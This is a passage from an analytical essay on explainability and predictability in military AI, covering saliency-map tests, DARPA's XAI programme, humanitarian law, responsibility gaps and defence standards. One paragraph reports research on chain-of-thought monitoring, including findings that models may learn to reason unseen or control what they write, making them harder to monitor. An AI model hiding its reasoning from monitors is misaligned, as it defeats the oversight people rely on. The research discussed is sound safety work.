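4. Repeat, layer by layer, until every weight is random.

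One test of an explanation map gradually erases everything the network learned. If the map still looks the same at the end, it cannot have depended on that learning. A companion test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from the first network's.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce explanations that don't depend on the model's parameters or training data, although both methods did well on other measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling did change the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects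 as well as name them, as a drone's camera software usually must. Explanations that engineers build into a network need checking too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the scrambling test on a network designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed a great deal, as they should.

Passing this test does not show that a method's explanations are accurate. A method that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because new weights would produce new speckle. Testers can also blank out the pixels that the explanation highlights most and check that the score falls more than when they blank out random ones. This check is imperfect too, because the network may react to the blanks themselves, which were not in its training images.

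Heat maps can still catch crude mistakes. Rudin cites a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She acknowledges that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Similarly, a heat map that shows a mine classifier reacting to a caption in the corner of an image is useful even if it doesn't show how the network handles real mines.

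### DARPA's programme

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA funded a programme to make machine learning explainable without giving up much performance. Gunning and Aha describe two intended users, an intelligence analyst who must decide which of the software's findings to report and an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. Eleven teams built systems. Some altered deep networks to learn features people could name, some developed interpretable models, and some inferred a simple model from a black box's behaviour, as LIME does. Another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

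Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. They planned to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, and to include a control condition using a leading system that could not explain itself. The experiments would measure users' satisfaction, trust, task performance and the accuracy of their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works. One test of a mental model was whether the user could predict what the system would do next.

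About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. Interpreting the explanations could also take enough effort to make users perform worse. Whether explanations improve military decisions overall is a separate question. Users' preference for explanations is not evidence that the explanations are faithful, since people may be just as pleased with a plausible but wrong reason.

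One system explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar cases from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, so people can understand a system fairly well without knowing whether it is right. Another technique checked whether a classifier was using the same kind of evidence as it had in training and corrected some of its errors, which raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9%.

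Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were hard to talk out of them. They also found that many software agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and hard to explain. This matters for self-steering drones, which often learn in the same way. If an agent's behaviour changes abruptly with small changes in its surroundings, there may be no short, accurate explanation of its strategy.

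Newer work has not settled these doubts. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that the field needs to change direction, partly because its tools can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. Language models have also raised new questions about whether explanations are faithful.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each word from the words before it, so this passage can influence the answer, unlike a justification that a user requests afterwards. If a staff officer asks a model why it recommended the northern route, the model generates new text, which may be plausible but unconnected to how it produced the recommendation.

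A chain of thought can leave things out, because the network does a great deal of calculation between one word and the next. Researchers can test for this by altering a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete.

Most recent research concerns a narrower use of the chain of thought, reading it to catch a model that is about to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues considered this method promising but imperfect and warned that it might not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the warning. Better pretraining and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement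 learning and model-generated training data could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI regards these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual monitor is a second AI agent that checks the first agent's actions and reads the reasoning behind them.

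A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of what drove its answer. It can reveal a mistake, such as wrongly assuming that a bridge is intact. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, a commander can't conclude that the factor played no part. One sentence may be enough to reveal misbehaviour, but a full explanation of why the model preferred one plan to another would have to include every factor that mattered.

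### What people want from an explanation

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind. In his example, someone asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle". It is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, even though spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, points out that such contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause.

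People also expect an explainer to select one or two causes, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They treat explanation as a conversation in which the explainer takes into account what the listener already knows.

Suppose a warship's software uses forty features and flags a contact that turns out to be harmless. The engineer who investigates may well want all forty Shapley values, because a large value for something like the hour of the day would suggest that the training data contained a coincidence. The officer on watch has perhaps a minute and wants to know why the software flagged the contact as an attacker rather than the airliner due about now. An explanation such as "It has left the airway and is sending no civilian code" would answer that question.

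The forty values would not, even if the officer had time to read them, because they compare the contact with whatever baseline the engineer chose, such as the average of past contacts, rather than with an airliner. If most past contacts were slow, a fast contact's speed will get a large value. But airliners are fast too, so the speed gives the officer little reason to rule one out.

Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to anyone else. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Short answers are also risky, because the designer may leave out the cause that mattered. An interface could reduce this risk by giving the contrastive answer first and letting the officer ask follow-up questions.

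### The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by keeping black boxes out of high-stakes decisions. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a version of this rule in which the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists, and black boxes would rarely qualify. She also makes a milder proposal, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

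A central question is whether interpretable models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between accuracy and interpretability, and illustrated it with a graph on which deep learning performed best and was hardest to explain. Rudin objected that DARPA had drawn the graph without any data, and Gunning and Aha call it notional. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as ages or speeds. In her project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

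Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it does not guarantee that such a model exists for any particular task.

Images and sound are the hard case because a short rule about individual pixels would be meaningless, as Rudin accepts, and the sonar networks described earlier had to learn their own features from raw images. Rudin proposes a network that classifies by comparison. In training, it selects parts of images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely each part of a new image resembles the prototypes and adds up the weighted scores. Listing these comparisons gives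 a faithful explanation because the network uses them to calculate its answer. Rudin reports that it is roughly as accurate as ordinary networks.

But a deep network still calculates the similarities. A sonar operator could see that the network had matched an echo to a known type of mine without knowing why it scored the two as alike when they looked quite different on the screen. Prototypes would make such a network easier to question, but it would still be much less interpretable than a list of three rules.

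Rudin's evidence comes mainly from courts, medicine, finance and power grids, and one of her arguments doesn't carry over to war. She answers the objection that people can game a model they can read by arguing that, if the model is well designed, gaming it requires real improvement. For example, a borrower who raises his credit score should also have become a better risk. But an enemy pilot who learns that the software flags contacts above 400 knots can fly at 390 and be just as dangerous. A navy that used readable rules would need to keep them secret and test them against opponents who had guessed them.

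For tasks that begin with images or sound, engineers can combine the two approaches. A deep network could turn a sonar image into a few named measurements, such as length, shape and height above the seabed, and a short rule list could use them to decide which objects to flag. The crew could then trace every decision back to the measurements. But if the network gave a mine the measurements of a flat rock, the rules would not flag it, and nothing in them would reveal the error.

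## Does responsible use require explanation as well as predictability?

Many people who want military AI to be explainable as well as predictable believe that lawful and responsible use depends on both. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to require both, along with reliability and traceability, in all military systems. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention.

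The reasoning behind such demands can be set out in five steps:

1. Commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. To do so, they must anticipate the weapon's effects.
3. They must also know why a system proposed a particular target.
4. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or understand.
5. Therefore nobody should use a system that lacks either predictability or explainability.

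The need to anticipate effects justifies requiring predictability, but not explainability. The case for explainability has to rest on the claims about targets and responsibility. The "or" in the responsibility claim leaves open whether foreseeing a result is enough to make someone responsible for it. If it is, an opaque but predictable system meets the responsibility requirement. Most of the dispute is therefore about who needs explanations and when.

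### What the law requires of an attacker

Four rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bear on the argument.

| Rule | What it requires | Foresight or reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Foresight of what the weapon will strike; arguably reasons, where a target's status depends on context |
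| Proportionality | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Foresight |
| Precautions in attack | Do everything feasible to verify targets, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Foresight when choosing a weapon; arguably reasons when verifying a target |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | Foresight; arguably reasons, to judge whether test results will hold elsewhere |

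Distinction is simplest for objects such as warships, which are military by nature. A civilian van that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Distinction is harder still for people, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a camera might not show whether they are doing so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a base, who is taking part if he means to help the enemy but not if he is stealing for personal gain.

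Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected at the time. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) points to the treaty's wording, such as "may be expected to cause", and notes that the law does not penalise reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Autonomous weapons make harm harder to predict because the user does not know which object will trigger a strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must check in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings.

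The duty to verify targets comes closest to requiring an explanation. An officer who receives a target from software has to check it, but the law does not specify whether to check it against the software's explanation or against separate evidence, such as an observer's report.

States are responsible for weapons reviews, and the ICRC says their reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain an autonomous weapon, and must review it again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* extends the duty to decision support systems that form part of the process for using a weapon. States outside the protocol may have no formal duty to review weapons, but Kwik and Van Engers note that an inherently indiscriminate weapon is unlawful for them too. Particular uses of a weapon that passes review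 can still be unlawful, as Lawfare, an American legal publication, notes of autonomous weapons.

### Explaining a system and explaining an output

In these legal arguments, "explain" often means something different from what heat maps or Shapley values provide. The ICRC wants users to understand the weapon's sensors, the target profile that triggers it, and its likely effects, including the risk of error. Users need this general knowledge of the system's behavior before launch.

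Article 36, a campaign group named after the weapons review rule, takes a similar view. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) say that a user need not be a programmer, noting that none of them fully understands the online platform they are talking over. But the user should be able to say which external conditions will make the weapon apply force. They imagine a network that has learned to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features it responds to, the user can say only that it will attack things that in some way look like tanks. They suggest this may be an unacceptable basis for a target profile. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* adds that a legal requirement for explicability would prohibit some kinds of system and give reviewers a basis for scrutinising others.

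Anyone who can list a weapon's triggers can predict much of what it will do, so the disagreement is partly about words. But a crew might predict the tank recogniser well without knowing what it responds to, like the crew with the mine classifier in the harbour. Article 36's test would count against the recogniser, while a test of predictability alone might not.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm that somebody ought to answer for, but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

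Kwik and Van Engers describe two ways in which an opaque system could shield its users, one of which is by making intent harder to establish. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the defendant knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems accept less, such as being aware of a risk and going ahead anyway, but a user with no idea how the AI behaves might not meet even that standard. They compare this with the case of Coscia, an American trader whose algorithm manipulated a market by placing false orders. The court in that case found intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for that function. If he had told a learning program to maximise profit and it had discovered the trick, that evidence would not have existed.

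The other concerns causation. When the wind blows a missile into an apartment block, the law still treats the person who fired it as the cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque system, investigators may not know whether the error came from the user's instructions, the surroundings or an enemy's attempt to deceive the system, so they cannot tell what anyone should have foreseen.

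Both problems are mainly about foresight. A commander who knows that a system mistakes one ambulance in fifty for a troop carrier has foreseen the risk, even if nobody can explain the mistakes. Ignorance of the risk is not always an excuse. The ICRC holds that launching an autonomous weapon without sufficiently understanding its effects is like firing blind and breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The attack would then be unlawful, but convicting the commander of a war crime would still require proof of intent.

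Reasons matter more after the event, because states must act to stop violations from happening again, and that usually means finding out what went wrong. If the same software runs in hundreds of weapons, all of them may need the repair. In the Lieber Institute article, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, grants that people also make mistakes, but suggests that others can identify and understand a person's errors and learn from them, which may be impossible with an AI process. This somewhat overstates how well human errors can be understood, since people can misremember their reasons or lie about them. Still, an investigator can question a witness about what he saw and check the answers against other evidence.

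Kwik and Van Engers therefore want interpretability mainly during development and review. They think a commander at the moment of attack needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in that situation, and that demanding more would probably be unreasonable and inefficient. But developers must pass on what they learn to users. In the Iraq war, a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A main reason was that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

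### Wood's objections

Wood goes further. He thinks that explanations have little value for the people who deploy weapons and may even make them less careful.

He begins with autonomous weapons already in service, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, munitions that detect tanks by sound or ground vibration, and ships' guns that fire at objects with a certain speed and heading. He is right that explainable AI is irrelevant to most of these, because they contain no AI. But a weapon that follows a few written rules already meets a requirement for explainability, so these weapons are not a reason to drop it.

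He argues mainly that predictability can be enough. A soldier who knows when a weapon will work and when it won't can use it lawfully without knowing why, since weapons training is not meant to produce designers and repairmen. He also thinks opacity matters less where targeting mistakes are unlikely, as in a dogfight between fighter jets.

Explanations don't help during an unmonitored mission because nobody is there to read them. Wood doesn't think that reading them beforehand would solve the problem either. The system's choices will depend on details such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of everything that might matter would be too long to use, and a shorter list could leave out the combination that causes a mistake.

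When a person is watching, the length of the explanation is again a problem. A short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause an error, while a full one takes time the operator doesn't have and may require an engineer's training to understand. An operator who has seen the system succeed many times may also treat its explanations as justifications and stop looking for flaws in them.

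Wood also worries that if every system provides explanations, commanders may assume that a crew trained on one can switch to another, or that any attentive person can operate any of them. Explainability could then become an "ethical check box" that allows systems into battle without competent operators. He accepts that explanations help engineers train a system faster and find out why it went wrong.

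Wood's example of what really goes wrong is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the advanced Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not to opacity. The case shows that a system can contribute to a disaster even if engineers can explain how it works. It is weaker evidence that operators don't need explanations, since a poor interface is partly a failure to give the crew information in a form they can understand.

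The objection about unwatched missions shows that live explanations should not be required on them. Reviewers still need explanations beforehand and investigators need them afterwards, and Wood himself sees value in explanations at both stages. The check-box objection applies equally to predictability, because a commander can approve a system with a good test certificate as uncritically as one that explains itself. Wood also leaves out systems that learn in the field, and he assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to miss some real targets in order to avoid wrongful attacks.

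### People as handlers

As an alternative, Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people regard themselves as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, as soldiers are of combat assault dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a good handler knows how it usually behaves and senses when it is likely to misbehave. Wood had earlier illustrated this with his own dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, one of which means that Buddy has found food and hopes to reach it first. A stranger sees only a dog sniffing, and a written guide would not help much, because a description like "faster than usual" means little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy usually sniffs.

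A handler would work with the system throughout its life. During training, the handler would see its data and mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler could refuse to use it for a strike that seemed too dangerous, and would answer for what it did, much as a dog handler answers for deciding to take off the muzzle. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks this closes the responsibility gap, because everyone knows in advance who is responsible.

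But naming someone does not make it fair to blame them. Minor and colleagues point out that a bureaucracy can always decide who will "carry the can", even if that person never understood the system. Blaming Wood's handler is fairer than blaming a scapegoat, but only if familiarity lets people foresee a network's failures.

There are reasons to doubt that the comparison between dogs and AI holds. A dog may bolt because it is frightened, and people have lived with frightened dogs for thousands of years. A network may fail because of a change to an image that a person would barely notice, like the one that led a network to label a minivan as a husky, and a handler would see nothing unusual beforehand. Wood himself notes that a fault can spread through a network of weapons, that an enemy can poison the training data, and that one error may be a sign of a wider defect, whereas a dog's mistake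 is usually specific to one situation. Soldiers may also grow too attached to robots, and he cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve one.

In 2024 Wood wrote that an animal psychologist would probably predict a particular dog's behavior far less well than its handler would. In a footnote to the later paper, he concedes that familiarity may not translate directly into predictability and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He adds that explanations could help a handler who knows the system well or could give a false sense of security, and that only experiments with real teams can settle the question. These concessions make the handler proposal compatible with a modest requirement for explainability. The proposal's best feature, the attempt to break the system during training, doesn't depend on the comparison with dogs.

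The proposal is also expensive because it requires a dedicated person for each system or small group of systems, and that person's knowledge goes out of date whenever developers retrain the network. This might be feasible for a few large unmanned aircraft, but it is hardly feasible for thousands of cheap drones.

### Can testing take the place of reasons?

People who can't rely on familiarity might rely on test results instead. The Lieber Institute article asks whether good results are enough when nobody knows how the system reaches its answers. The system may be giving right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a disastrous answer. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect.

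Wood would test the system in as many conditions as possible and teach handlers to distrust it in new ones. This is good advice, but it assumes that someone can recognise which conditions are new to the network. The Lieber Institute article requires testers to do something even harder, which is to list every factor that can make a system go wrong. Kwik and Van Engers quote computer scientists who say that nobody can compile such a list for a complex task. If they are right, testing can reduce but not remove the need for explanation.

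Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque weapons and still comply with humanitarian law, but they acknowledge that more interpretable systems may perform worse. If an opaque weapon hit half as many civilians as an interpretable one, the duty to minimise civilian harm would be a reason to prefer the opaque one, as long as the test results could be trusted in the conditions where the weapon would be used.

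The Lieber Institute article proposes treating trustworthiness as a matter of degree. States would set higher thresholds for systems whose errors could do more harm, perhaps ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Commanders could then assume that the systems issued to them were lawful within the stated limits. This is more practical than banning all unexplainable systems, since states fighting for survival would probably ignore such a ban. However, there is still no agreed way to measure trustworthiness on such a scale, and commanders would be justified in relying on the review of a system only if that review was sound.

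### A missile-defence gun

The easiest case for Wood is a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It follows a few rules about speed and heading and has to fire within seconds, so an explanation of each shot would come too late to be useful. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person can usually intervene.

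Advocates of explainability have little to object to here, because reviewers can read the gun's rules and users can state what triggers it. The two sides would disagree only if engineers replaced the rules with a neural network. Even then, extensive tests against missiles over open sea might justify using the network there, because few other things fly towards a warship that fast.

The conclusion depends on the gun's location as much as on the gun itself. Near an airport, the same rules could select an airliner as a target. The crew would need to know that in advance, and the danger would be obvious if they could read the rules. If the gun used a neural network instead, they would depend on someone having tested it against airliners.

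### A system that nominates people

Suppose software uses phone records, movements and contacts to score each person in a city, then sends an officer the names of the highest scorers as proposed targets. It has been right about 90% of the time in every month of use. The software is predictable, in that a list of 200 names will contain about 180 fighters and 20 civilians, but the officer does not know which people on the list are the civilians.

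Predictability in this sense cannot make the attacks lawful. The duty to verify applies to each target, and the protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian if there is doubt. A handler with years of experience might sense that this month's list is worse than usual, but the officer would not know from that whether the man at number 37 is a fighter or a courier who delivers to fighters.

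The officer needs evidence about the man, and the reasons for his score could help to find it. If the score is high because he changes phones often and visits a particular building, the officer can ask whether he repairs phones or has a relative there. The ICRC therefore wants interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how inputs led to it, how heavily each dataset counted and how current the data are. But even an accurate explanation of the score would describe only how the software produced it, so it could show that the man resembles known fighters but not that he is one.

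An opaque system might therefore be acceptable as a source of leads, if officers investigated each one independently and dropped those they could not confirm. Handlers use a search dog's alert this way when they open a bag before accusing its owner. But officers with a long list and a short deadline end up approving leads instead of investigating them. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that this is already happening with AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They say human oversight there nominally meets the requirement for a person in the loop, but automation bias, opacity and institutional incentives undermine it. Explanations would remove only the opacity, and a plausible one might even speed up approval, which researchers can test by experiment. Limiting how many names an officer may approve in an hour could protect the people on the list better than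 explanations would.

### An accurate system whose reasons are wrong

The last case is a version of the tank recogniser. In trials it finds 98 of every 100 tanks and almost never reports a civilian vehicle. But the tanks on the test range stood on ground that their tracks had churned up, while the civilian vehicles were parked on roads. The network has learned to detect churned mud, so in farming country in spring it will report tractors as tanks.

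Every tank that it finds is a lawful target, whatever the network responded to. The fault lies in the commander's belief that the next target will also be a tank. Under the ICRC's standard, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing whether civilian vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The commander could reply that the weapon had passed its review with excellent results, and according to the Lieber Institute article, he would have been entitled to rely on that review. Responsibility would then shift towards the state that reviewed the weapon.

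Wood could correctly say that better testing would have exposed the problem. A trial with tanks on tarmac and tractors in mud would have been enough, but someone would have had to think of it among endless possible trials. A heat map that highlighted the ground instead of the vehicles would have pointed to that trial at once, and the trial would then have shown whether the system was relying on the ground.

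Here the developers and reviewers need to know the reason before anyone deploys the weapon. Once they have found the fault, they can retrain the network or forbid its use near farmland. Soldiers can follow that restriction without seeing a heat map.

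## What states and armed forces require in writing

The tank recogniser's dependence on mud would be discovered before deployment only if someone had a duty to look for it. Armed forces create such duties through principles, directives and standards, and states have spent three years in Geneva trying to agree on duties for autonomous weapons. Nearly all of the resulting texts call for some form of predictability or explainability, but few are specific enough to show that a system doesn't comply.

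### Principles, directives and a white paper

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its definition of traceability includes part of explainability, since relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development. NATO followed in 2021 with six principles. One combines explainability and traceability, and another requires well-defined use cases and testing within them. A third, governability, which EDA repeats in its own list of properties, requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the department nor NATO lists predictability by name, but governability depends on it, because people can't recognise unintended behaviour without a fairly clear idea of what the system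 was supposed to do.

These principles are vague partly because they apply to everything from missiles to payroll software. NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" does not specify who must understand what. One supplier could try to meet it with a good manual and another with a heat map for every image, and a tester would have no grounds for failing either.

The British Ministry of Defence went further in November 2024 with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, contains standing rules for the ministry and the armed forces.) JSP 936 turns the ministry's earlier ethical principles, which include understanding and reliability, into duties for particular people. For example, project teams must assess ethical risks, and senior officers must answer for how their organisations use AI. An auditor can therefore fail a team that skipped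 its assessment. But JSP 936 sets no general score that a system must reach, so a team could complete every step and still field a classifier that nobody understands well.

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 makes firmer demands than the principles, but it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Testers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Relevant personnel must be able to explain the weapon's technologies and data sources, and trained operators must find its controls easy to understand. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Because those officials can refuse, the directive is closer to a pass-or-fail test than the principles are, though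 it sets no maximum error rate. Only the broader principles cover planning software like the tools in the Las Vegas trial.

EDA's 2025 white paper covers all military AI but is not binding, and EDA presents it as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry. Employees of Airbus, Thales and MBDA helped write it, and those companies would have to meet any standard based on it. Its main value is an annex that proposes ways to measure individual properties. The American and NATO principles contain no such proposals.

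The last row of this table is the report on autonomous weapons that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026.

| Instrument | Relevant requirement | Who is bound | Scope | Can anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | Personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology; AI is reliable within defined uses | US Department of Defense | All its AI | Only if other rules say what "appropriate" means |
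| NATO principles (2021) | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" and reliable within defined uses | Member states, politically but not legally | All AI in defence | Only if other rules say what "appropriately" means |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons work as anticipated; relevant personnel can explain their technologies and data sources | US Department of Defense | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Partly: tests are compulsory and officials can refuse approval, but no error rate is set |
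| JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant people understand systems and their outputs; systems are demonstrably reliable | UK Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through their contracts | All AI in UK defence | Auditors can check the process, but there is no general pass mark for systems |
| EDA white paper and annex (2025) | The system can explain how it determined an output | Nobody | All AI in defence | Engineers can calculate a score, but there is no pass mark |
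| Geneva report (2026) | People can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects | Nobody | Lethal autonomous weapons | No |

The instruments that cover all military AI are the least specific, and the most demanding instrument covers only weapons. Software that proposes targets for human approval can therefore be subject to weaker written requirements than a weapon that selects its own targets, even if officers approve nearly every target the software proposes.

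China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and lists five characteristics of the unacceptable kind. One is that the weapon learns on its own and develops beyond human expectations; in other words, it is unpredictable. Another is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon would qualify.

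Directive 3000.09 is likely to change. President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the day he signed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. Both news agencies were relaying a *Washington Post* article of 26 September. A revision could keep the directive's testing rules, or it could leave human judgement as a general aim and remove the reviews that enforce it.

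### From a definition to a test

The EDA annex gives each property a code, a definition and usually a metric, so readers can trace a single requirement to a test. EDA defines explainability, coded TAID-12 (TAID stands for "Trustworthiness for AI in Defence"), as including data provenance, meaning where the data came from, and the ability to explain how an AI system's output is determined.

The definition also gives two reasons for wanting explanations: to understand the factors behind a decision and to increase users' trust in the system. The second goal is questionable, because if a classifier is wrong 40% of the time in smoke, a good explanation should make users trust it less in those conditions.

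The proposed metric estimates how explainable a piece of information is by measuring how relevant it is to a predefined set of "archetypal questions". These are general questions, such as why something happened or how. If r(I, q) is the relevance of the information I to the question q, on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest version of such a score for m questions is the average

E = [r(I, q₁) + … + r(I, qₘ)] / m

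A warship's software might flag a radar contact and display: "The contact has left the airway and is sending no civilian code. The software was trained on five years of North Sea tracks." An engineer might then score this message.

| Question | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Why did the software flag this contact? | 0.9 |
| How did it combine the evidence? | 0.3 |
| Where did its data come from? | 0.8 |
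| When should the officer doubt it? | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** |

The annex doesn't list the questions or set a pass mark, so nobody can tell whether a score of 0.5 is good enough. An engineer could raise the average to 0.67 by dropping the last question, even though it is the one the officer on watch most needs answered.

A more serious weakness is that the metric can't detect an unfaithful explanation, because an explanation can be relevant without being true. If the software had really reacted to the hour of the day, the sentence about the airway would still score 0.9, because it would still be a relevant answer. The metric also doesn't account for the reader. A ten-page explanation that covered every question would score very well but be useless to an officer with a minute to decide.

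The self-steering drone in the Agency's use cases could score well or badly on TAID-12 depending on which questions are on the list. The performance readings its operator watches are highly relevant to "Is it about to hit something?" but much less so to "Why did it turn left?" An engineer could calculate a score, but could not decide from the annex alone whether the drone passes or fails.

Some other entries in the annex are much easier to use. Availability, for example, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for 190 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 190/200, or 95%, and it fails if the contract specifies 98%. The entry for reliability lists five things to evaluate:

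- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on data that differ somewhat from it
- the ability to recognise data that differ greatly from it
- how well the system estimates its own confidence
- resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered

These cover most of what earlier sections called technical predictability. A buyer would know what to measure but would still have to set a threshold for each.

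Interpretability is the weakest entry. The European Defence Agency (EDA) defines it partly as explainability and, instead of giving a metric, refers the reader to two methods, LIME and COVAR. LIME produces explanations but doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the model. The robustness entry requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do.

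A testable requirement for explainability might have trained watch officers review 200 recorded alarms, 40 of them false, with 30 seconds for each. Using the software's explanations, they would have to reject at least 32 of the false alarms, accept at least 144 of the 160 correct ones, and do better than a similar group without explanations. Engineers would also have to change the factors that the explanations name and confirm that the software's output changes, because a persuasive but false explanation might happen to help officers on those 200 alarms. Such a trial would take a good deal of officers' time, and its result would hold only for similar crews and conditions. The white paper recommends that EU defence bodies develop a standardised evaluation framework for general-purpose AI models, and a test of this sort could form part of it.

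### Four words in Geneva

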